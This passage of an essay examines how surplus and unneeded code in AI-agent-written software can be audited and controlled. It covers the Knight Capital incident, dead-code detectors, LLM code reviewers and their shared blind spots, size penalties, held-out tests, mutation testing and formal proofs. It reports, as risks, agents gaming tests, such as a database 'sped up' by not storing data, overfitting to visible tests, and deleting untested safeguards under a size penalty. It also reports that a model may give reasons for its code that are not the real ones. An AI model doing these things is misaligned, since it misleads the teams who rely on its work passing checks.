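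In July 2012, Knight prepared new code to replace Power Peg. The new code reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the eight servers when copying the new code to them. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

When the market opened on 1 August, the seven updated servers handled their orders correctly. On the eighth server, the reused flag started Power Peg. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than four million trades in 154 stocks. While looking for the cause, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven working servers, which caused Power Peg to start on those servers too.

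Knight's programmers had written Power Peg openly and for a good reason. Later changes made it a hidden behaviour, and each of them could have passed every test of the functions that Knight still used. The order doesn't describe Knight's test suite, but the SEC concluded that retesting Power Peg in 2005 could have revealed the problem. However, a team seldom has a reason to test a function it has stopped using.

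The case also shows a weakness in the decay argument, because damage to untested code doesn't necessarily make it harmless. By 2012, Power Peg had lost the part that made it safe but could still send orders.

Old code was one of several causes. Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop the trading. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty in its first case under a rule that requires brokers to control such risks.

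Knight also had no check comparing the orders leaving the software with those coming in. Such a check could have caught the flood of trades from 212 customer orders, even if nobody at the firm remembered that Power Peg existed.

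## What an auditor can still establish

While Knight Capital's system was flooding the market, its staff had to work out what their own software was doing, and one of their attempted fixes made things worse. An audit tries to work that out before something fails. A program is auditable if somebody can say what each part does, why it is there and who is responsible for it.

Surplus code makes all three harder. The auditor has more to read and may not be able to tell whether an unexplained block is a leftover or an undocumented safeguard. The auditor can sometimes ask a human author, but a coding agent's session ends when the task does, and a later session may start without any record of the earlier one.

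A team can save the full log of an agent's work, and Goel and colleagues used such logs to trace unneeded blocks of code to the step in which an agent wrote them. A team with good logs may know more about where a line came from than a company whose programmers have all left. But the only reason recorded for a line is the one the model gave, which may not be the real one.

### Reading every line

Reading is the most general method, because a reader can notice problems that nobody thought to test for, but it is slow. At 300 lines an hour, a program of 100,000 lines takes about 333 hours to read, or more than eight weeks of full-time work. If a fifth of the program is surplus, reading the surplus takes about 67 of those hours.

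Reviewers already avoid reading long changes in full. *Modern Code Review*, summarising research by Gonçalves and colleagues, reports that people mostly read a change from start to finish when it is under 175 lines. With larger changes, they may approve the easy parts quickly or look for the central change and work outwards.

A record that somebody reviewed the code doesn't show that anybody understood it. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. 82% said that developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before accepting it. But 58% said they understand the code's intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests.

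### Looking for code that does nothing

A coverage report lists the lines that ran during testing, but this is little help here because whether a line ran is not a reliable sign of whether it is useful.

A team can also record which code runs in actual use, but this can only show that code is unused, not that it can never run. A routine that prepares annual tax forms may go unused for eleven months. Monitoring would have correctly shown that Knight had stopped using Power Peg, which was a good reason to delete the code but didn't make it safe to leave in place.

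Dead-code detectors look for code that can never run or whose result the program never uses. Most apply fixed rules, which miss a lot. *DCE-LLM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected 62 patterns of unreachable code, of which the programming tool IntelliJ IDEA recognised only 18. In one pattern, the code sorts a list in ascending order and then has a branch for when the first element is larger than the last. That branch can never run, but a tool can detect this only if it can reason about what sorting does.

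Chen and colleagues built a detector from two language models. The smaller one estimates how likely a piece of code is to contain dead code. The detector then removes or masks each line in turn, repeats the estimate, and flags the lines where it drops most. The larger model assesses the flagged lines, explains its assessment and proposes a repair. The detector found 94% of the samples with unused code and 96% of those with unreachable code, compared with 47% and 83% for GPT-4o. It raised few false alarms.

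These results come from favourable conditions. The labels for unused code came from existing tools, so the 94% measures agreement with those tools. The researchers inserted the unreachable code themselves, although they tested the detector on patterns absent from its training data. The smaller model can process only 512 tokens (short pieces of text) at a time, far fewer than most programs contain.

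No future tool can find all dead code either. *Coding Guidelines and Undecidability* (Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill, 2022) explains the underlying result from the 1930s, that no tool can determine for every program whether it finishes. Suppose a tool could always determine whether a given line will ever run. We could take any program with a fixed input, add a line at the end, and use the tool to check whether that line runs. It runs only if the rest of the program finishes, so the tool would also determine whether any program finishes.

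No tool can correctly predict, for every program and input, whether the program will finish. If one existed, we could write a program that reads another program's text and uses the tool to predict whether that program would finish when given its own text. Our program would then do the opposite, looping forever if the prediction is that the other program finishes and stopping if the prediction is that it doesn't. When we give our program its own text, the prediction is wrong either way.

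Every detector of dead code must miss some of it, flag some live code or sometimes give no answer. This limit applies to programs in general, but a tool may still give a complete answer for a particular program, especially a simple one.

Even a perfect dead-code detector would leave most of the unneeded code in place, because most of the unneeded blocks that Goel and colleagues probed were live.

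### A circuit whose disconnected parts mattered

Dead-code detection assumes that a part with no connection to the output can't affect it. This assumption failed in an experiment that Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex published in 1996. He used artificial evolution to configure a reprogrammable chip to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one. The system loaded each candidate onto a real chip and scored its output voltage. The evolved circuit occupied an area of only 100 cells and worked without a clock, the regular signal that keeps most digital circuits in step.

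Thompson tested which cells the circuit needed by fixing their outputs at constant values. Most were unnecessary. But the circuit performed worse when he fixed a few cells that had no wired path to the output. These cells may have influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic effects. The circuit also performed worse when he moved it to another part of the same chip.

Ordinary software is much easier to analyse. A programming language defines how one part of a program can affect another, for example by setting a variable or writing to a file. In the earlier four-line example, nothing read r2, so deleting the line that set it was certain to be safe. An auditor can also copy a program exactly, run it on a different machine and record every intermediate value.

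Still, real programs have more hidden connections than a four-line example. Suppose a bug in a C program writes one value past the end of a list, onto an unused variable. If somebody deletes that variable, the stray value may overwrite something important. Removing a useless calculation can also change the timing of a program whose parts run simultaneously. Some programs build the name of a function while running, so a search of the text won't find the call.

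In Thompson's experiment, evolution could exploit any property of the chip that improved the score, including ones an engineer would have avoided. Software tested on only one machine can similarly come to depend on that machine's peculiarities. Some of the chip's cells looked irrelevant on the wiring diagram, but Thompson found by experiment that they were crucial. A software auditor can also experiment by changing part of the program and watching the result, but this shows only what happens on the inputs the auditor tries.

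### Tracing code to a requirement

The methods so far help to establish what code does, but the aviation standard DO-178C also requires developers to show why the code is there. DO-178C replaced an earlier version in 2011, and authorities around the world use it to evaluate aircraft software, according to *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019). *DesCert* (2022) lists the standard's five levels, from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software whose failure would have no effect.

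*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) explains that at level A, developers must link the system's requirements to two levels of software requirements and then to the source code, and must be able to follow the links in both directions. By following them forward, developers can check that every requirement has code that implements it and tests that cover it. By following them backward, they can check that every piece of code serves a requirement. Code that serves none is called extraneous, and developers have to deal with it even if it works correctly.

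DO-178C distinguishes dead code from deactivated code. Dead code is there by mistake, has no requirement and can't run in any configuration of the aircraft's computer. Developers normally remove it. Deactivated code is there on purpose and has a requirement, but it is switched off in some or all configurations. An example is a function meant for a different model of aircraft. Developers may keep deactivated code if they show that it can't run by accident.

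Power Peg was extraneous code that Knight had kept. It would not have counted as dead code, because it could still run, or as properly deactivated code, because Knight no longer had a use for it.

Coverage reports are more useful under this standard because developers must base their tests on the requirements. If those tests don't run a line, the developers have to say whether a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the line shouldn't be there. We can compare the methods on the four pieces of code we added earlier to a program that returns 2x+4.

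| Added code | Coverage report | Dead-code detector | Tracing each line to a requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| `if x > x: r0 = 7` | Shows that the assignment never ran | Can flag it | Flags it |
| `r5 = x * 3` | Shows nothing unusual | Flags it | Flags it |
| `r0 = r0 + 5`, then `r0 = r0 - 5` | Shows nothing unusual | May miss it | Flags it |
| `if x == 4096: r0 = 0` | Shows that the assignment never ran | Keeps it, because it can run | Flags it |

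Tracing works best here, but the results in the last column hold only if somebody honestly traces each line to a requirement. If developers link only whole functions to requirements, all four additions pass, because the function that contains them has a legitimate purpose.

The links between requirements and code can also be wrong. *ReqToCode* (2026) notes that developers usually keep them in separate spreadsheets or project-management tools, which gradually stop matching the code as both change. It proposes making requirements part of the codebase. Coding agents could make this easy, because each change begins with a task description and the system can record the link immediately. But a model can invent a plausible requirement for almost any block of code, so a link is good evidence only if the requirement existed before the code and somebody other than the code's writer checks that the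 code serves it.

### Review by another model

Another language model can read far more code than a person can. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) measures how reliable such reviews are, using three recent Claude models and 90 agent-written patches for the web framework Django. All 90 had passed the original benchmark's tests, but the researchers classed 55 as wrong, mostly because they failed a stricter set of tests. Each reviewer received the task description and could run the code and write its own tests.

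| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted, low effort | Wrong patches accepted, high effort | Correct patches rejected, low effort | Correct patches rejected, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% | 6% | 9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% | 6% | 11% |

If one patch in six is wrong before review, roughly the rate Shen and colleagues found for Django, then review by Opus at high effort nearly halves that share, to about 9% of the patches it accepts.

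The reviewers may have done better than these figures suggest. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, a model that examined the tests judged that the task description didn't require the behaviour the patch got wrong. Accepting some of those patches may have been reasonable, and a reviewer's error rate is hard to measure when people haven't settled what the code should do. In every setting, the reviewers' acceptance rate was lowest for wrong patches where the description did require the behaviour, but there were only six of these.

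Other studies also find that model reviewers miss many defects. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested reviewers on 174 real changes that had each introduced a known bug, and the best reviewers found only about a third of the bugs. Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found 8.1%, although the study's model judges rated 78% of its comments useful. A team that saw only the comments could easily overlook how many bugs the reviewer had missed. In Kumar's *SWE-PRBench* (2026), eight models found 15% to 31% of the issues that human reviewers had raised, and did worse when given more of the surrounding code. The models in *CR-Bench-v2* are older than those Shen and colleagues tested, so newer reviewers may do better.

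Asking a model to be stricter can cause new mistakes. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that detailed prompts can lead models to report errors in correct code. An agent that acts on such a report may break a working program.

### Whether reviewers share the writer's blind spots

If two reviewers each accept 45% of wrong patches and their mistakes are independent, both will accept about 20%. If they always miss the same faults, the figure stays at 45%. When Shen and colleagues had Opus repeat 20 reviews at high effort, it never changed its verdict. The sample is small, but it suggests that asking the same model again adds little.

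Most AI reviews of agent-written code are done by the same product that wrote the code. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 248,641 agent-written changes that had received an AI review, and the same product had written and reviewed 208,145 of them. These products may have used different models for writing and reviewing, and people may have reviewed the changes too.

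*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to overrate weaker models, particularly ones from the same provider, because they accept wrong answers that they would have given themselves. The risk of accepting such errors is greater without a written specification. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a reviewer with only the code can check whether the code is consistent with itself, but not whether it does what somebody wanted.

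*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested whether a different model finds different mistakes. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, a third of them code and the rest tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the same Claude model in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. Repeated reviews by one model shared 52% to 62% of their findings, while reviews by different models shared 37% to 46%.

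The blind spots therefore seem to overlap only partly. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so some of the gain may come from using a better reviewer. Song used an automatic matcher to identify which errors each review had found, and didn't check the results by hand. On the code alone, Claude scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 at reviewing Claude's work.

The reviewer's ability can matter more than its independence. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models write solutions to 116 programming problems, then had a reviewing model correct them without running the code. When Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed GPT-5.5's solutions, the share that passed hidden tests rose from 71.6% to 89.7%. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's solutions, the share fell from 91.4% to 82.8%, because the reviewer repaired three programs and broke 13. When Claude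 reviewed its own solutions, the share did not change. Claude solved more problems alone than it did by correcting GPT-5.5's attempts, so the improvement may have come only from having a stronger model work on the problems.

*The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that agents will replace human reviewers, concedes that writers and reviewers may share blind spots and proposes requiring several different agents to agree. Five independent reviewers that each accept 45% of wrong patches would unanimously accept only about 2% of them. But if each also rejects 6% of correct patches, requiring all five to agree would block about 27% of correct patches. If the reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, they would let more wrong patches through and block fewer correct ones.

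Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimated the effect of shared mistakes for ten language models used as judges. The average correlation between their errors was 0.21, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical errors. With n judges and an average correlation of r, a standard formula for the equivalent number of independent judges is:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

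With a correlation of 0.21, ten judges are equivalent to 10/(1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, independent ones, which matches the estimate by Hossain and colleagues. A thousand judges would be equivalent to fewer than five. The correlation could be higher or lower for code reviewers, but adding more reviewers will bring diminishing returns if they share mistakes.

### The dispute over reading code

No method here fully replaces a careful reader, but few teams have enough careful readers for the amount of code agents write. Osmani (2026), in *The Code Nobody Reads*, argues that people don't need to read every line, as long as every change receives some review and one person owns the decision to release it. How much a team can leave unread depends on how much effort it takes to check the code in other ways and how hard it is to undo a failure those checks miss. Osmani helps build a coding tool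 and admits to not being neutral.

Osmani points out that human reading misses a lot. Anthropic estimated that an automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. All of these bugs had escaped the existing checks, so the figure measures what automated review could add to them, not how well it would work alone.

Osmani also cites a 2013 Microsoft study in which only 14% of 570 review comments concerned defects. In the others, reviewers mostly shared knowledge, suggested better approaches or maintained the team's standards. This weakens the case for reading as a way to find bugs, but it also means, as Osmani accepts, that a tool that finds bugs replaces only part of what reading does.

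In *AI Has No Wisdom and Neither Will You*, the programmer Alexandru Nedelcu (2026) predicts that projects nobody reads will become impossible to maintain. Nedelcu doubts that anyone can define a fitness function for maintainable code, because training a model requires an immediate score and the effects of poor design take months or years to appear. People who no longer read or write code also stop learning from mistakes, so they become less able to notice the problem.

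Nedelcu offers experience and argument, not measurements. The SlopCodeBench results support the claim that agents' code gets messier, but the problems were too short to show effects that take months or years to appear. Nedelcu also complains that models "simplify" code by splitting functions into pieces that make sense only together. Splitting functions produced most of the improvement in complexity scores that Chapados and colleagues measured, so better scores don't guarantee code that is easier to understand.

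An obvious reply is that agents will maintain the code instead of people. *Write-Only Code*, published by the investment firm Heavybit, predicts that much of the software companies run will never be read by a person, although someone must still be responsible for it. It proposes measuring "code reading coverage", the share of code that a person has read. This would show how much code a team hasn't read, but it would count skimming as reading. A line that someone understood last year may also behave differently now because of changes elsewhere in the code.

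Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* examines StrongDM's rule against human review and argues that existing law assumes someone reviewed the code. If unread security software fails, it is unclear whether the blame would fall on the engineers who designed the process, the company that supplied the model or the company that sold the product. Customers can't easily judge the risk, because no standard defines an adequate satisfaction score and contracts still use disclaimers written for software that people wrote and checked.

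The Knight Capital case suggests that the law can hold a company responsible even if nobody there understood the code. The SEC penalised the firm for inadequate controls and didn't need to find a person who knew what Power Peg would do. The case doesn't settle how responsibility should be divided within a company or between a company and its suppliers. In the survey that Kerner describes, respondents considered a change that one agent writes, another reviews and an automatic system releases. 48% would hold the person who requested the change accountable, and 14% the person who approved it.

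Osmani's rule would settle this by requiring a named owner before the release. An owner who hasn't read the code can still choose the tests, limit the damage a failure could do and prepare a way to reverse the change. But the owner also has to know which changes need a closer look, and 68% of the survey's respondents said reviewers don't consistently know this.

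## Changing what is selected for

An owner who doesn't read the code still chooses the rule for accepting changes. That rule can penalize length, use different tests or require a proof. Each option rewards something slightly different from what the owner wants.

### Hard limits on size

The simplest way to control bloat is to limit the number of nodes in a tree or its depth. Many GP systems check the size of each child made by crossover and, if it is too big, replace it with a copy of one parent.

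This copying favors programs near the size limit. Suppose the limit is 100 nodes. A parent with 98 nodes often produces oversized children, and the system then copies the parent intact instead. A parent with 40 nodes nearly always produces a child within the limit, which crossover may have damaged. Programs near the limit are therefore copied intact more often, and they fill the population. Size limits tend to produce long, stringy trees close to the maximum size, while depth limits produce bushy trees in which most branches reach the maximum depth.

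A system can avoid the problem by giving oversized children a fitness of zero, or by discarding them and trying again. The limit must also be large enough to allow a solution. A rule of thumb is to estimate the size of the smallest solution and add 50% to 200%. In the earlier task of returning the larger of 2x and y, `max(x+x, y)` has five nodes, so the limit would be from 8 to 15. Most limits in that range would still allow the bloated nine-node version.

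### A price on every node

Parsimony pressure makes size part of the score. The computer selects parents by an adjusted fitness:

adjusted fitness = f − c × size

Here f is the original fitness, where higher is better, and c is the penalty for each node. The system still uses f to decide whether a program has solved the problem.

If c is too small, programs bloat anyway. If c is too large, size matters more than ability. In the earlier example population, programs of 10, 20 and 30 nodes had fitness values of 1, 2 and 2. With c = 0.2, their adjusted scores are −1, −2 and −4, so the least capable program ranks first. A one-node program with a fitness of 0 would score −0.2 and beat all three, so selection would soon fill the population with tiny, useless programs.

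The right price depends on the problem and changes during a run. Poli and McPhee used their equation for average size to calculate it afresh in each generation. When selection is proportional to fitness, the expected change in average size equals the covariance of size and fitness divided by the average fitness. The covariance is positive if larger programs tend to be fitter. Charging c per node reduces it by c × Var(size), where Var is the variance, so the expected change is zero when:

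c = Cov(size, f) / Var(size)

In the example, the three sizes have shares of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the average size is 20 and the average fitness is 1.7. The average of size times fitness is 0.3×10×1 + 0.4×20×2 + 0.3×30×2 = 37, so the covariance is 37 − 20×1.7 = 3. The variance of size is 0.3×10² + 0.3×10² = 60, so c = 3/60 = 0.05.

| Program size | Share of population | Fitness | Adjusted fitness | Chance of selection |
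|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.214 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.571 |
| 30 | 0.30 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.214 |

The expected average size in the next generation is 20, compared with 21.8 without the penalty. In runs of 500 generations on the six-bit multiplexer, this rule kept the average size close to its starting value. A variant could make the average size rise and fall in a wave.

The derivation doesn't cover tournament selection, where the average size may still drift. The rule also keeps the average steady but doesn't remove surplus code that is already there. If every program has the same fitness, the covariance is zero, and so is the penalty on size. Under the rule, the 30-node program scores no better than a 10-node program that is half as fit, so the search may take longer to find a good solution that needs many nodes.

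### What a size penalty would reward in a coding agent

A size penalty would give a coding agent a reason to delete useless code, but also any safeguard that the tests don't check. Suppose a payment function has six lines that reject negative amounts, and no test uses a negative amount. Deleting those lines shortens the program without changing its test score, so the adjusted score rises however small the penalty is. The shorter program would also be selected if length were used only to break ties. More than half of the code that Goel and colleagues removed by test-based pruning was needed.

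The way a team measures length matters too. If it counts lines, an agent can put several statements on one line. If it counts only the code in its own files, an agent can replace a short function with a large outside library, which improves the size score but gives the team more code to trust.

Size control can still be worthwhile. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, it shortened evolved selection rules considerably without lowering their scores. It is safest where tests already cover the behaviour the team cares about.

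### Less bloat, but still overfitting

Shorter programs might also be less likely to overfit, since they have less room to store peculiarities of the tests. Researchers could check this with operator equalisation, a method that grew out of the crossover bias theory. It sets a target number of programs of each length and rejects children whose length group is already full. This stops crossover from flooding the population with tiny programs.

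*Operator equalisation, bloat and overfitting* (2009) tested two versions of operator equalisation on predicting how much of a swallowed drug reaches the bloodstream. Both eliminated bloat and produced smaller programs than standard genetic programming, and these programs did no worse on new data. *Using Operator Equalisation for Prediction of Drug Toxicity with Genetic Programming* (2009) then applied the method to a second drug problem. It again eliminated bloat, but the programs still overfitted. The paper concluded that bloat and overfitting are independent.

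The results show that programs can overfit without bloat. Bloat may still make overfitting worse on some problems, so "independent" may be too strong. But Smith and colleagues found that removing surplus code from GenProg's patches didn't affect overfitting, and one of the worst overfitted programs, `return true`, is one of the shortest. To reduce overfitting, a team has to change the tests.

### Tests kept out of the search

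A held-out test is useful because selection can't have favoured programs that pass it.

*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) used held-out data to compare agents based on Claude and Codex. The agents tried to reduce an error score on data about Quran recitation, and knew that this hidden set existed. All five runs did worse on the hidden set than on the visible one. Codex's best run had a visible error of 0.0075, compared with 0.0441 for Claude's best run, but its hidden error was slightly higher, at 0.0869 compared with 0.0796. Another Codex run had a visible error of 0.0451 but a hidden error of 0.5882, which a team could not have predicted from the visible scores alone.

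Held-out tests lose value each time their results guide a choice, even if no agent ever sees the tests. Suppose a team has 20 versions of a program, each of which handles a different 80% of inputs correctly. On 100 held-out tests, their scores will typically vary by about four percentage points in either direction, and the luckiest version will probably score around 87%. If the team keeps that version, it will still handle only about 80% of new inputs correctly, the same as the others.

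In an experiment in *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent looked for a way to predict a model's score on 107 tasks from its results on 32 of them. It had data from six models and received a validation error for each method it tried. Over 34 methods, this error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. The improvement did not carry over to a seventh model, whose results the researchers had withheld. The error on that model rose from 3.90 to 4.00 points, though it was the only model withheld.

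A larger held-out set can be reused more times and still be reliable. *Certified Long-Horizon Code Agent Evolution via Validation-Gated Skill Optimization* (2026) proves a bound for a loop that uses one set to accept or reject a series of changes. The required number of tasks grows with the logarithm of the number of possible sequences of decisions. If the loop accepts ten of 100 proposed changes, there are about 17 trillion possible sequences. At 95% confidence, supporting the tenth accepted change then requires roughly ten times as many tasks as supporting a single decision. The bound holds only if the loop retains nothing from rejected changes, so it doesn't cover an agent that learns from the error messages after each failure.

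Held-out tests can also be too similar to the visible ones. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), coding agents improved programs that learn from flight data. The agents tuned the programs on flights from 2006, and the researchers scored the programs on other flights from that year. On a million flights from 2007, only a third of the gain remained. The agents' starting program did slightly better on 2007 than on 2006, so 2007 wasn't simply harder.

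### New tests in each round

A team can draw a new sample of tests in each round instead of protecting a fixed set. Suppose a program is wrong on 1% of inputs. It has a 37% chance of passing 100 random tests, and if those tests never change, it will keep passing them. With 100 new tests in each round, its chance of passing all ten rounds is 0.99^1,000, or about 0.004%.

This works only if the team can keep producing tests. Random inputs are easy to generate, but each one needs a correct expected result, and a team that could calculate those results automatically might not need the new program. Rotating through a fixed stock of tests gives less protection, because the search will eventually have used them all.

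Changing the sample also makes selection noisier when programs have graded scores. In *Image classification by evolving bytecode*, Pike (2025) evolved programs to recognise the handwritten digits 0 to 3 and selected them on batches of training images. Over 50 generations, average accuracy on unseen images rose from 25% to about 50% in the best runs. Some programs with high accuracy on unseen images lost because they did poorly on a particular batch. Pike believes this noise helps prevent overfitting, but didn't compare the results with those from a fixed sample.

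### Separating the tests from the code

*EXECCRITIC* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) assigns repairing code and writing tests to separate agents, to keep one agent's misunderstanding from getting into both. The test agent receives the problem description and the faulty program, but not the repair. The system accepts a test only if the faulty program fails it, then freezes the test so the repair agent can't weaken it.

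Separating the test writer from the repair agent made the results worse on its own. On SWE-bench Verified, the repair agent solved 61.2% of tasks without these tests and 57.3% with tests from another copy of the same model, so enforcing bad tests can be worse than leaving them out. With tests from a stronger model, GPT-5.6-sol, it solved 65.3%. Tao and colleagues then trained both agents for their roles, and together they solved 72.6%. The trained repair agent solved 68.3% without the tests, so the tests and the extra attempts they prompted added 4.3 percentage points.

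### Measuring a test suite's strength

Before a team relies on its tests, it can use mutation testing to estimate how many faults the tests would catch. The mutation score is the share of mutants that fail the tests.

The tests for the earlier function, which returns the smallest of three numbers, might catch eight of ten mutants. One survivor ignores the third number, and a test with the input (3, 2, 1) would catch it. The other only reorders the comparisons, so no test should catch it. The best possible score is therefore 90%, but a person or model has to examine the survivors to find that out.

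Unlike coverage, a mutation score depends on whether the tests detect a change in the code. *SWEPATCHTEST* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that tests which catch more mutants also tend to catch more real faults, although some real faults have no counterpart among the usual mutants. The main drawback is computing time. Running a ten-minute test suite on 1,000 mutants takes about a week on one machine.

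A high mutation score doesn't show that the program is right. If the original has a bug and the tests require its wrong output, a mutant that fixes the bug will fail the tests and be counted as a fault. The score also rises only when tests reject mutants, so an agent could raise it by writing tests that require incidental details, which would catch many mutants but also reject many correct programs.

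Lu and colleagues therefore measured whether tests accept correct patches as well as whether they reject incorrect ones. They collected 27,749 correct and 54,830 incorrect patches for 619 programming tasks, using the official tests to classify them. Twelve coding agents wrote tests for the tasks. A test suite counted as fully right if it failed on the faulty program, passed on the developer's fix, and correctly accepted or rejected every other patch.

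| Model | Recognised the developer's fix | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Tasks fully right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.3% | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.1% | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.1% | 80.2% | 40.6% | 6.0% |

The last column is a very strict measure, because a single mistake across about 133 patches was enough to fail a task. Lu and colleagues had also removed tasks that most agents found easy. The middle columns are more useful to a team deciding whether to rely on generated tests. GPT-5.6-sol's tests rejected the most wrong patches but accepted only half of the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.8 was more balanced, rejecting 74.1% of wrong patches and accepting 76.5% of correct ones.

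The better choice depends on the consequences of a mistake. If half of all candidates are correct and these average rates apply, up to about 19% of the patches that GPT-5.6-sol's tests accept will be wrong, compared with up to 25% for Claude Opus 4.8. A team that can easily produce more candidates may prefer the stricter tests.

Some of the mistakes are debatable. In one task, the web server Caddy couldn't start when a setting contained several network addresses. The official tests checked the order of the addresses, but GPT-5.6-sol's test ignored it. Its test also required an error when the setting was empty, which the official tests did not require. The task description didn't mention the order or the empty setting. GPT-5.6-sol's test rejected 66.2% of the wrong patches and accepted 49.1% of the correct ones, but a different reading of the task would have changed both figures.

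Agents can learn to write better tests. When Lu and colleagues trained a small model on examples chosen by how well the tests separated correct patches from wrong ones, the share of tasks it got fully right rose from 1.3% to 3.9%. Its average success rate at repairing programs on SWE-bench Verified also rose, from 67.5% to 71.8%.

### From tests to proofs

A proof can cover every input. The team writes the specification in a formal language, and the agent supplies the code and a proof that the code meets the specification. A program called a proof checker then examines every step and rejects the proof if any step is invalid.

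For the earlier program that returns 2x+4, the specification could be that the result equals 2x+4 for every whole number x. The version with the line `if x == 4096: r0 = 0` passes all the tests from 0 to 100, but it can't be proved to meet the specification because it gives the wrong result when x is 4096. If the loop accepts only changes with a valid proof, the program will still meet the written specification after a thousand changes. Useless code can still build up, because changes that don't affect the result, like the other three additions in that example, can also be proved correct.

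Until recently, proofs took too much work for most software. The proofs for CompCert, a verified C compiler, have eight times as many lines as the compiler, according to *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), a post from the developers of Dafny, a language for verified programs. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that AI would change this, because a language model can safely make mistakes in a proof, since the checker rejects faulty attempts and the model can try again.

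### How far proofs reached in 2026

The largest project so far dealt mostly with code that people had written. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The work started from fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of unusual inputs to find crashes. Claude proved that the programs would not crash on any input within set limits, and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

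Claude's no-crash proofs cover only 239 entry points, inputs under 64 MB and a mathematical model of the processor and operating system, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that they came to about 180 million lines, which the proof checker can process but no person could read.

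Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) points out that logic bugs, in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. For example, a shop's software can charge 18-year-olds the wrong price without crashing.

Agents can also write new software together with its proofs. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, used them to build security software in SPARK, a programming language designed for proof. The software has 77,700 lines, nearly all written by agents, and the proof tool confirmed all 49,280 statements it had to check. For one encryption method, the agent needed about six hours of human supervision, whereas a junior developer had needed six weeks for a comparable version. Philipp estimates from this single comparison that supervision fell by a factor of roughly 20 to 40.

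For most of the collection, Philipp's proofs rule out errors such as overflows and reading outside a list, but don't show that the code computes the right result. Only a few basic components have proofs that their results are correct.

*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the harder task of proving that code does what it should. The agents had to write both the code and the proofs for 43 software projects with 2,705 specifications in total. With 90 minutes per project, the best agent, which used GPT-5.5, proved 87.3% of the specifications and completed 27 projects. The unfinished parts mostly depended on properties of a whole project, which required the agent to prove a chain of supporting results first.

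Requiring proofs can favour code that is easy to prove over code that runs fast. In five cases, an agent replaced an algorithm that was hard to reason about with one that was correct and simpler but less efficient. The agents proved all 250 specifications in these cases, compared with 201 when they had to use the original code.

A team can add a speed test to counter this. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, describes lean-zip, a file-compression program that agents repeatedly tried to speed up. The program had to keep a proof that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. It eventually compressed 212 MB of files in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 seconds for a version written in Rust, although other libraries were faster and lean-zip used more memory.

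Lorica contrasts this with an agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, yet still passed its tests. A proof that stored data remains available would have blocked that change. But the proof must cover the right property. lean-zip's guarantee that decompression returns the original file doesn't ensure that compression makes files smaller, since a "compressor" that left every file unchanged would also meet it.

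### What a valid proof leaves open

Philipp found several faults in code that had passed every proof. In a program for secure remote connections, the agent swapped two of the values used to derive encryption keys. When Philipp tried the program with the widely used OpenSSH, the two sides seemed to connect, but the first encrypted message failed. Nobody had specified the order of the values, so no proof depended on it. In another case, the agent wrote an encoding step that was correct only for the smallest version of an encryption method. Published test examples for the larger versions exposed the mistake.

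Tests therefore remain useful after a proof, especially if they come from someone other than the code's writer. They can also check properties outside the specification. For example, a correct encryption program may still leak a secret through the time it takes to run, and Philipp checked for this with separate measurements.

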